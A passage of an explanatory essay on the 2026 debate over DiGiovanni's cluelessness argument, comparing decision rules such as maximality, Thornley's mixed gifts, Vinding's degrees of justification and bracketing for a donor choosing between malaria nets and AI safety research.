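The argument could depend on how large the unknown effects are. Suppose the known effects of the safety programme add up to +0.0058. If the unknown effects are between −0.003 and +0.003, the total is between +0.0028 and +0.0088, so it is always positive. If they are between −0.01 and +0.01, the total is between −0.0042 and +0.0158, so it could be negative. DiGiovanni has a strong case that unknown effects don't cancel exactly. His case that they are always large enough to reverse the sign is weaker, and relies on how often people have had to reverse their judgements in the past.

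### Lock-in and simple arguments

Another reply is that nobody needs to foresee the whole future if some event will soon lock in one of a few outcomes, because we would only have to push towards the better ones. DiGiovanni answers that we cannot control our effects on such events precisely enough, and that we picture the outcomes too coarsely to compare them. He already grants the most favourable part of the reply in his model, which assumes that the four outcomes last and that nothing else matters.

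Suppose we also grant that benevolent humans are better than rogue AI, and rogue AI better than malevolent humans. The programme moves two percentage points of probability away from rogue AI, nine tenths of it to benevolent humans and one tenth to malevolent ones. With *B*, *R* and *M* as the values of the benevolent, rogue AI and malevolent futures, the gain is

0.018 × (*B* − *R*) − 0.002 × (*R* − *M*)

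If *R* is 0.5 and *M* is −0.5, the programme gains 0.007 when *B* is 1 and loses 0.0011 when *B* is 0.55. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to tell whether the programme gains or loses, because a small chance of a much worse future can outweigh a large chance of a slightly better one.

Focusing on lock-in helps because it reduces a boundless question to a few comparisons. The programme in this example does good whenever *B* exceeds *R* by more than about 0.11. Someone with good reasons to expect a gap that large, and to trust the nine-to-one split, would know that the programme does good. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has such reasons, and the earlier cases mostly support him.

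Some people prefer to trust simple arguments. "Work on AI safety makes AI safer" takes one step, while "safety work makes products better, which attracts investment, which starts a race" takes several. If each step has a 70% chance of being right, a one-step argument is right 70% of the time and a four-step argument only 24% of the time. By this reasoning, it seems safe to ignore the complicated effects.

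DiGiovanni replies that complicated effects can matter a great deal together even if each is unlikely. Suppose there is one effect we can predict in one step, and each further step doubles the number of effects but halves the probability of each. The expected number of effects is then the same at every number of steps. If the number of effects grows more slowly than that, the simple effects dominate, and if it grows faster, the complicated ones do. Nobody has counted the effects, so neither side has much of an advantage here. Although simplicity gives us good reason to doubt any particular story about how a project might backfire, it gives us little reason to conclude that all such stories are false.

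### The same limits in ordinary life

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that people also lack precise models and overlook possibilities when they make ordinary decisions. If they aren't clueless about those decisions, it is unclear why they should be clueless about what is good for everyone.

DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He thinks two options become impossible to compare when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone deciding whether to take a painkiller for a headache doesn't know everything the pill will do, but it will help her head on almost any reasonable way of filling in the gaps. She knows roughly how it works, and it has helped before in similar situations. Nobody has that kind of understanding or record for the long-run effects of AI research.

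In the question session, someone raised a harder version of Ngo's point, asking whether we would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement if we had a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies. DiGiovanni suspected that we would, though he found it hard to imagine exactly what such a theory would be like.

In a related reply, Gregory Lewis argues that good forecasters' guesses about hard political questions beat chance, so similar thinking should make our guesses about the best acts better than chance too. DiGiovanni answers that we have to weigh this weak evidence against the biases in what occurs to us. A small advantage over chance also wouldn't settle the question when the range of probabilities is wide. Suppose someone's probabilities that a project does good run from 30% to 70%, and her intuition, which favours the project, is right 55% of the time.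 Taking her intuition into account moves the range to about 34–74%, which still includes values above and below 50%.

DiGiovanni explains why there should be a line between ordinary choices and cosmic ones, but it is much harder to show that every real choice falls on the side where we can't know whether it does good or harm. If we assume that human extinction would be bad, it is easy to judge that nobody should press a button that is certain to cause it. It is a little harder to judge whether to stop a group that is trying to release a deadly virus, because a failed attack might teach the survivors to defend themselves better. It is harder still to judge whether to persuade a government to take pandemics seriously. At some point in this sequence, we may become unable to tell whether the action does good or harm, but the general argument doesn't establish where. Asked whether people are always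 clueless, DiGiovanni made the weaker claim that, for now, they "probably" are when comparing any two actions.

### Estimating how much more thinking would change

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays, but the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds significantly (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key parts of the argument. The winning essays mainly proposed different ways of comparing acts when expected values are imprecise.

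One shortlisted essay, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), tries to measure how likely a reversal is. It treats unawareness as reasoning a person hasn't done yet. In the beef example, someone might already know that people will eat more chicken instead, but not have worked out what follows. Working it out changes her mind about campaigns against beef, even though she learns nothing new about the world.

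Let *v* be her current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and *R* the total squared change she expects in that estimate if she keeps thinking. West assumes that a rational person can't predict the direction of these changes, since she would otherwise change her estimate now. The chance that unlimited thought would reverse the sign is then at most

1 / (1 + *v*² / *R*)

The limit is 10% if *v* is three times the square root of *R*, and 50% if the two are equal. She can estimate *R* from how much her mind has changed so far. If each new consideration matters less than the one before, she can expect little further change, so she can stop thinking and act.

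West compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which searches for longer when the move it ranks best keeps changing. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess engines have learned from a huge number of games and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions, while the future may be unlike anything we have seen. West replied that the formula doesn't depend on familiarity, but he accepted that the estimate of *R* does.

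That estimate is the weak point. West has to assume that people first think of the considerations they judge most important, which he calls his key controversial claim. If they don't, they can infer little from a long quiet period about what is left. If *v* is 1 and the square root of *R* could be anything from 0.25 to 2, the limit on the chance of a reversal ranges from 6% to 80%. The method also starts from a single value of *v*, although under the conceptual premise we don't have one.

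Still, West addresses the right question, because DiGiovanni's idealised self has the same evidence as the real person and differs only in how well she reasons. West's formula makes part of the empirical premise depend on how often careful thinkers reverse their judgements without learning new facts, which people can study. He thinks such reversals are rare, and that the best examples involve facts nobody had at the time. The formula does not protect against missing facts, and he says a person's best guess about the long-run future could still be quite bad.

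DiGiovanni has proposed testing forecasting methods in several fields where people have discovered game-changing considerations at different rates, to see which methods stay reliable as the rate rises. If a method stayed reliable even in the fields with the most such discoveries, that would be a reason to trust narrower ranges in a model like his. Someone would still have to argue that the method also works for a future shaped by superintelligent systems.

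## How to choose if the sign stays unknown

Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument still has to decide what to do with her money. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when an option's sign is undetermined, and people with identical beliefs can end up giving differently depending on which rule they follow.

Suppose a donor has $4,000 and is choosing between malaria nets and AI safety research. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the nets would save one life. They would also change the population's size, and she thinks the long-run effects of that change could be worth anything from −40 to +40 lives in expectation. In total, the nets could then be worth anything from −39 to +41 lives in expectation.

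The research would do as much good as saving 1,000 lives if it helps, and as much harm if it backfires. If *p* is the probability that it helps, its expected value is

1,000 × *p* − 1,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000 × (2*p* − 1)

She thinks *p* could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, so the research is worth between −300 and +500. These figures are illustrative, except for the one life that the nets save.

### Acting on a best guess

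The simplest rule is to settle on one probability and use it. If her best guess is that the research has a 55% chance of helping, its expected value is 100 lives. If she also guesses that the long-run effects of the nets balance out, their expected value is one life. She should then fund the research, as she should for any *p* above 50.05%. If her best guess were 49%, she should fund the nets.

Gregory Lewis defends exact best guesses, but he agrees with Greaves that a donor who makes one up and moves on is making a mistake. He thinks the mistake is acting on a guess that a little more thought could easily change. There is no point in investigating how a gift will reshuffle future conceptions, because nobody can improve on an even guess. The effect of a larger population on the long-run future is very hard to study but not hopeless. He thinks effective altruists have probably erred by studying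 the easy questions in great detail and making naive guesses about the more important ones.

On this account, cluelessness is a reason to investigate. Suppose a study would move the donor's guess from 55% to either 45% or 65%, with equal probability. After the lower result she would buy nets, worth 1, and after the higher one she would fund the research, worth 300. The average is 150.5, compared with 100 if she gives now, so she could spend up to about a third of her money on the study and still do more good on average.

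Lewis also thinks people usually have some sense of which probabilities are more plausible. He might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but still find one more reasonable. DiGiovanni's objection that exact numbers are arbitrary is strongest when a small difference in probability would change the decision. Here the donor would need a reason to choose 51% over 49%, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

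### What maximality permits

Maximality permits her to fund the research, buy the nets or keep the money, because each is better than the others under some reasonable distribution. If she were certain that the nets had no long-run effects, they would be worth exactly one life, and she could no longer justify keeping the money, though she could still fund the research or buy the nets.

Evidence can change this. A result two and a half times as likely if the research helps as if it backfires would move her range for *p* to about 57–88%. The research would then be worth at least 147 lives, more than the nets could be worth, so maximality would require her to fund it. But if her set had included probabilities as low as 1%, she would need a result more than 100 times as likely. Lewis's example is a coin of unknown bias. If someone's set includes every probability of heads between 0 and 1, no number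 of tosses will narrow it. How quickly evidence can settle a donor's choice therefore depends on which of the distributions she counts as reasonable is slowest to change.

Maximality also permits either option in cases where hardly anyone thinks both are acceptable. In the forum thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (Tremlett, 2026), Ben West pointed out that a single counterexample would refute DiGiovanni's conclusion, and Vasco Grilo proposed one. It compares killing the 100 people doing most to reduce uncertainty about the effects of our acts with giving those people $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture.

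DiGiovanni agreed that everyone should prefer the grant, all things considered. But he denied that this preference comes from an impartial comparison of total consequences. When Michael St Jules asked whether any act he had ever done was better by that comparison than an alternative, DiGiovanni answered "I think no." He made an exception for an imaginary case of Thornley's, in which a person and a puppy are trapped in a box that will implode in ten seconds. Not kicking the puppy is better there because the choice can't affect anything outside the box.

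In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell treats this kind of result as a reason to reject the argument. He compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, the view that we should doubt even that the outside world exists. Someone who gave up every belief she couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost none left. This is a good reason to trust the judgment that the grant is better than the killings. It helps the donor much less, because her choice isn't obvious. West asked whether someone who accepts that a donation is better than torture should also accept that AI alignment is better than misalignment, and the thread didn't settle this.

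### The 2026 competition

Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes for responses to DiGiovanni and reserved a much larger special prize for "an original solution to cluelessness, or a critique decisive enough to move the debate".

Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, according to Aldred and Tremlett. Magnus Vinding and an entrant using the name Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. The judges saw some promise in all three essays but not enough to award the special prize, which remains open.

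### Thornley's mixed gifts

Thornley's argument needs a third option. Suppose the donor can give to technical safety research or to a campaign for regulation. Research would save 100 lives if AI companies would adopt good safety methods voluntarily, and the campaign would save 100 if they wouldn't. Otherwise, each would save none. The nets save one life for certain, leaving aside their long-run effects. The donor's probability that companies would adopt the methods ranges from below 1% to above 99%.

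| Gift | Lives saved if the probability is 0.5% | If it is 50% | If it is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Campaign for regulation | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Nets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research if a fair coin lands heads, campaign if tails | 50 | 50 | 50 |

He then argues as follows:

1. Neither research nor the campaign is better than the nets under every distribution. On DiGiovanni's normative premise, the donor therefore has no reason to prefer either one to the nets. But the nets are never the best option, and choosing them seems wrong, so the premise looks false.
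2. Even if the premise is true, the coin flip is better than the nets under every distribution. She is therefore justified in preferring the flip to the nets, which contradicts the conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.
3. This holds in general. If an option isn't the best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of the other options is better than it under all of them.
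4. If an option is the only best one under at least one distribution, no other option or mixture is better than it under all of them.

Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that isn't best under any of the probabilities the donor leaves open, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under at least one of them. The donor can find a permissible option by choosing whatever is best under the probabilities she would give if forced to name them. In the original example, a forced guess of 55% would lead her to fund the AI safety research. But the nets are better whenever *p* is low, so if those are her only two options, both are permissible.

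He thinks his rule excludes a lot in practice. To pass, a $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation would have to be better than a gift of $4.99 or $5.01. However long we reflect on our present evidence, we are unlikely to single out exactly $5. A commenter replied that a cent might make no difference, in which case the three gifts tie and the $5 gift could still be one of the best.

The argument against the nets also depends on the other gifts doing no harm when they fail. Suppose that research and the campaign each cause 100 deaths when they fail, instead of saving no one. The coin flip then has an expected value of zero under every distribution, and the nets are the best option when the probability is between 49.5% and 50.5%. DiGiovanni thinks that safety work can do serious harm, so the donor's real choice may be closer to this version.

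Clifton, one of the judges, called the argument "really neat" but thought that being best under a single probability distribution was very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another, where it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause. He didn't want such weak support to override other plausible moral views. He also doubted that people can tell which of their options are best under at least one distribution. Thornley accepted that he may have overstated how close his rule comes to ordinary maximising, because it lets a person use different probabilities for each decision.

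### Deferring to a better-informed self

Clifton also doubted whether the donor has to prefer the coin flip to the nets. Before the coin lands, flipping it is better under every distribution. But she knows that however it lands, she will again have no reason to prefer the gift it picked to the nets. Her later self will know everything she knows now and also how the coin landed. If she defers to that better-informed self, she has no reason to prefer the flip now, and buying the nets is still permissible.

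Thornley replied that Clifton would have to give up one of the argument's plausible assumptions, such as that she may prefer an option that is better under every distribution. Clifton suggested adding to her set some distributions on which the coin is linked to what AI companies will do, so that the flip would no longer be better than the nets under all of them. Thornley objected that nobody who thought it over would believe in such a link. Clifton answered that the extra distributions might describe how she should choose rather than what she believes.

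Deference can also count against an option. Thornley imagines someone who remembers once finding an alternative better than option B, but has forgotten what it was. It seems wrong for her to choose B, because her earlier self knew something she doesn't.

DiGiovanni's normative premise is itself a form of deference to an idealised version of the donor. That idealised donor might settle on any *p* from 35% to 75%, and so might favour either AI safety research or nets. Deferring to her therefore permits either gift.

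### Preferring one gift to a degree

Vinding objects to maximality because it lets a single probability distribution block a verdict that all the others support. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he imagines a group of people who will be tortured for life unless someone acts. Depending on the distribution, the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, but would require acting if a tiny piece of new evidence ruled out the added nanosecond. He finds it implausible that such weak evidence could matter so much when all the earlier evidence made no difference.

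He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. One simple measure, which he offers only as an example, compares the midpoints of the two ranges and divides the difference by the sum of their half-widths. For the donor, this gives

(100 − 1) / (400 + 40) = 0.225

where 1 would be a full preference for the research, −1 a full preference for the nets, and 0 no preference. The research is therefore slightly better.

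The preference depends on where the ranges end. If she thought *p* ran from 25% to 65% instead of 35% to 75%, the research would be worth between −500 and +300, and the result would be −0.23, which slightly favors the nets. DiGiovanni made a similar complaint in the comments. When he weighs all the reasons, he doesn't see why he should consider the upper end of a range further from zero than the lower end.

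A commenter asked why the midpoint should mean anything, since each distribution in the set is just one acceptable way of representing the evidence and it makes no sense to call one of them an outlier. Vinding replied that people can already tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they could only sort them into two groups.

Clifton found the idea of degrees novel and interesting, but feared that the edges of people's ranges are too fuzzy to support even a judgment of degree. He also objected that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse Vinding's measure. Vinding gave an example with four distributions:

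| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with the background added | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the background added | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the same background to both options changes which has the higher midpoint, from A to B. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the background changes what a person can expect overall. But it is hard for the donor to accept that their choice should depend on events that neither gift affects.

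Mogensen, another judge, asked how the graded approach relates to maximality, under which one option either is or isn't preferable to another. Vinding mostly recommends doing more research and building up money and people for later. He mentions making future AI systems cooperative as one plausible cause, but wants donors to fund such causes only in proportion to how well justified they are.

### Setting the unclear effects aside

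Bracketing means choosing by the effects one can evaluate and setting aside those one is clueless about. Clifton has defended the idea, and in 2025 Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé worked out two formal versions. In the donor's case, it seems to favour the nets, because she knows they would save a child and can't tell whether any alternative would help the far future.

The two versions can disagree. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose total welfare is clearly higher under one option. To illustrate with numbers from an example by Kollin and colleagues, suppose the nets would give a child a benefit of 1, and the effects on two future people, Ben and Cleo, depend on some fact whose probability could be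 anything from 0 to 1.

| Gift | If the fact holds: child, Ben, Cleo | If it doesn't: child, Ben, Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| AI safety research | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

The nets are better for Ben only if the probability is above two thirds, and better for Cleo only if it is below one third, so it is unclear which gift is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing leaves both out and recommends the nets, because they are clearly better for the child, the only person left. Top-down bracketing recommends the research, because it gives the three people a total of 20, compared with 11 from the nets, whether or not the fact holds. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version because it can choose an option that is certain to produce less total welfare.

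*Impartial Partially* defends it by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. The child could object if the donor funded the research, but neither Ben nor Cleo could object if she bought the nets, because from what she knows now, neither gift is clearly better for them.

Mogensen questioned how the essay identifies people. If we call whoever would get 20 from the research Twiggy, then buying nets is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who could object after all. DiGiovanni moved somewhat towards the bottom-up version but expects it to give little guidance. The nets would be good for some far-future people and bad for others, and many of these people would exist only if the donor chose a particular gift. It is unclear how to weigh the good effects against the bad.

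Bracketing doesn't have to count against AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety cuts the risk by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Across eight billion people, that saves an expected 0.32 lives, about a third of what the nets save. Their estimate of the risk is 0.1%. If it were 10%, and the money removed the same proportion of it, the research would save an expected 32 people now alive. The nets are the better choice if the risk is below about 0.3%, or if the donor can't tell whether the research would protect even the living.

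### How the grouping changes the answer

DiGiovanni warns that people can divide a gift's effects in many ways, and that different divisions favour different gifts. The donor could say she is confident that nets save lives and clueless about everything else. She could equally say she is confident that there is some likely way the nets would raise existential risk, making a huge and happy future less probable, and clueless about everything else. If she ignores whatever she is clueless about, the first division favours the nets and the second counts against them.

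Grouping by person removes some of this freedom but can give strange results. Toby Crisford, a forum user, imagines an act that has three effects:

- The person who acts gets a tasty snack.
- It leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in 100 years.
- It changes the chance of a lasting dictatorship, but nobody can tell in which direction.

The dictatorship would also affect the injured person's life, so it is unclear whether the act is good or bad for them overall. A rule that groups effects by person therefore leaves that person out, and the choice depends only on the snack. A rule that sets aside only the dictatorship would count the injury, which clearly outweighs the snack. Crisford thinks the first rule gives the wrong result.

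One response is to group effects by moments of a person's life, so that the moment of injury counts separately. This may fit his intuition better, but DiGiovanni points out that which moments exist in the far future depends even more on small changes today. Some moments will exist only if the donor buys the nets, which brings back the problem of balancing those moments.

### Bracketing in favour of the long term

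*Cross-category irrelevance*, a shortlisted essay by the entrant IsaacD, divides effects by moral category instead of by how well we can predict them. Someone who exists and suffers has a claim on us, but nobody is wronged when a possible person never exists, however good their life would have been. On this view, the value of creating extra happy people can never outweigh a claim.

This removes much of the uncertainty about the value of a huge future, while keeping the interests of everyone who will actually live. IsaacD compares an energy policy that prevents dangerous warming with one that allows it and spends the savings on creating large numbers of happy new minds. He prefers the first because people who live through the warming would be harmed and so have a claim, while the new minds would have no claim if they were never created.

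The resulting duty is to avoid imposing foreseeable catastrophic harm on future people. It applies to AI because misaligned systems might kill or injure people who have claims. However, this duty is clearer about what AI companies must not do than about where a donor should send $4,000. She would still have to show that the research she funds lowers the risk, and IsaacD accepts that cluelessness is a bigger problem for choosing between projects than for avoiding the harm itself.

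The view also has drawbacks. It implies that a gentle extinction to which everyone agreed would wrong nobody. It doesn't help us compare a future run by AI systems with one run by humans, since both would contain beings with claims. And a donor who accepts it has much less reason to care about asteroids or pandemics for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born.

### Which gift each rule supports

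The table applies the rules to the donor's original choice between AI safety research and nets.

| Rule | Verdict on the research | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| One best guess of 55% | Supports it | A best guess below about 50% favours the nets |
| Maximality | Permits it | Evidence strong enough to raise the lowest *p* above about 52% would require it |
| Deference to an idealised self | Permits it | Grounds to expect that self to favour one gift |
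| Thornley's rule | Permits it | A third option that is better than it under every distribution |
| Vinding's midpoint measure | Supports it slightly | Moving the range for *p* down by ten points favours the nets |
| Bottom-up bracketing | Advises against it if only the child's stake is clear | Confidence that it protects people alive now from a risk above about 0.3% |
| Cross-category irrelevance | Supports it if it clearly lowers the risk of catastrophe | Doubt about whether it lowers that risk |

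She could also be unsure which rule is right. Vinding suggests acting on rules that can rank the options rather than rules that often can't, and maximality itself would usually permit this. Whether she should then favour the research or the nets would depend on which of the rules that can rank them she found most plausible.

DiGiovanni has considered applying bracketing to moral views instead of effects. If impartial altruism can't rank the two gifts, the donor can set it aside and follow her other moral views. A view that gives priority to people in urgent need today would then favour the nets. Matt Wahl, a reader in the discussion that Tremlett hosted, came to think that cluelessness is pervasive. But he was still confident that giving a tenth of his income to very poor people is better than spending it on a holiday, and this pushed him towards causes with near-term benefits.

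How a donor divides up moral views can matter as much as how they divide up effects. If the donor counts concern for people who might die in an AI catastrophe as a separate view, that view could support the research as strongly as another view supports the nets. In an entry listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a user called Ameenah argues that this kind of bracketing needs a rule for dividing up moral views, and that the argument for near-term causes fails once bracketing has such a rule.
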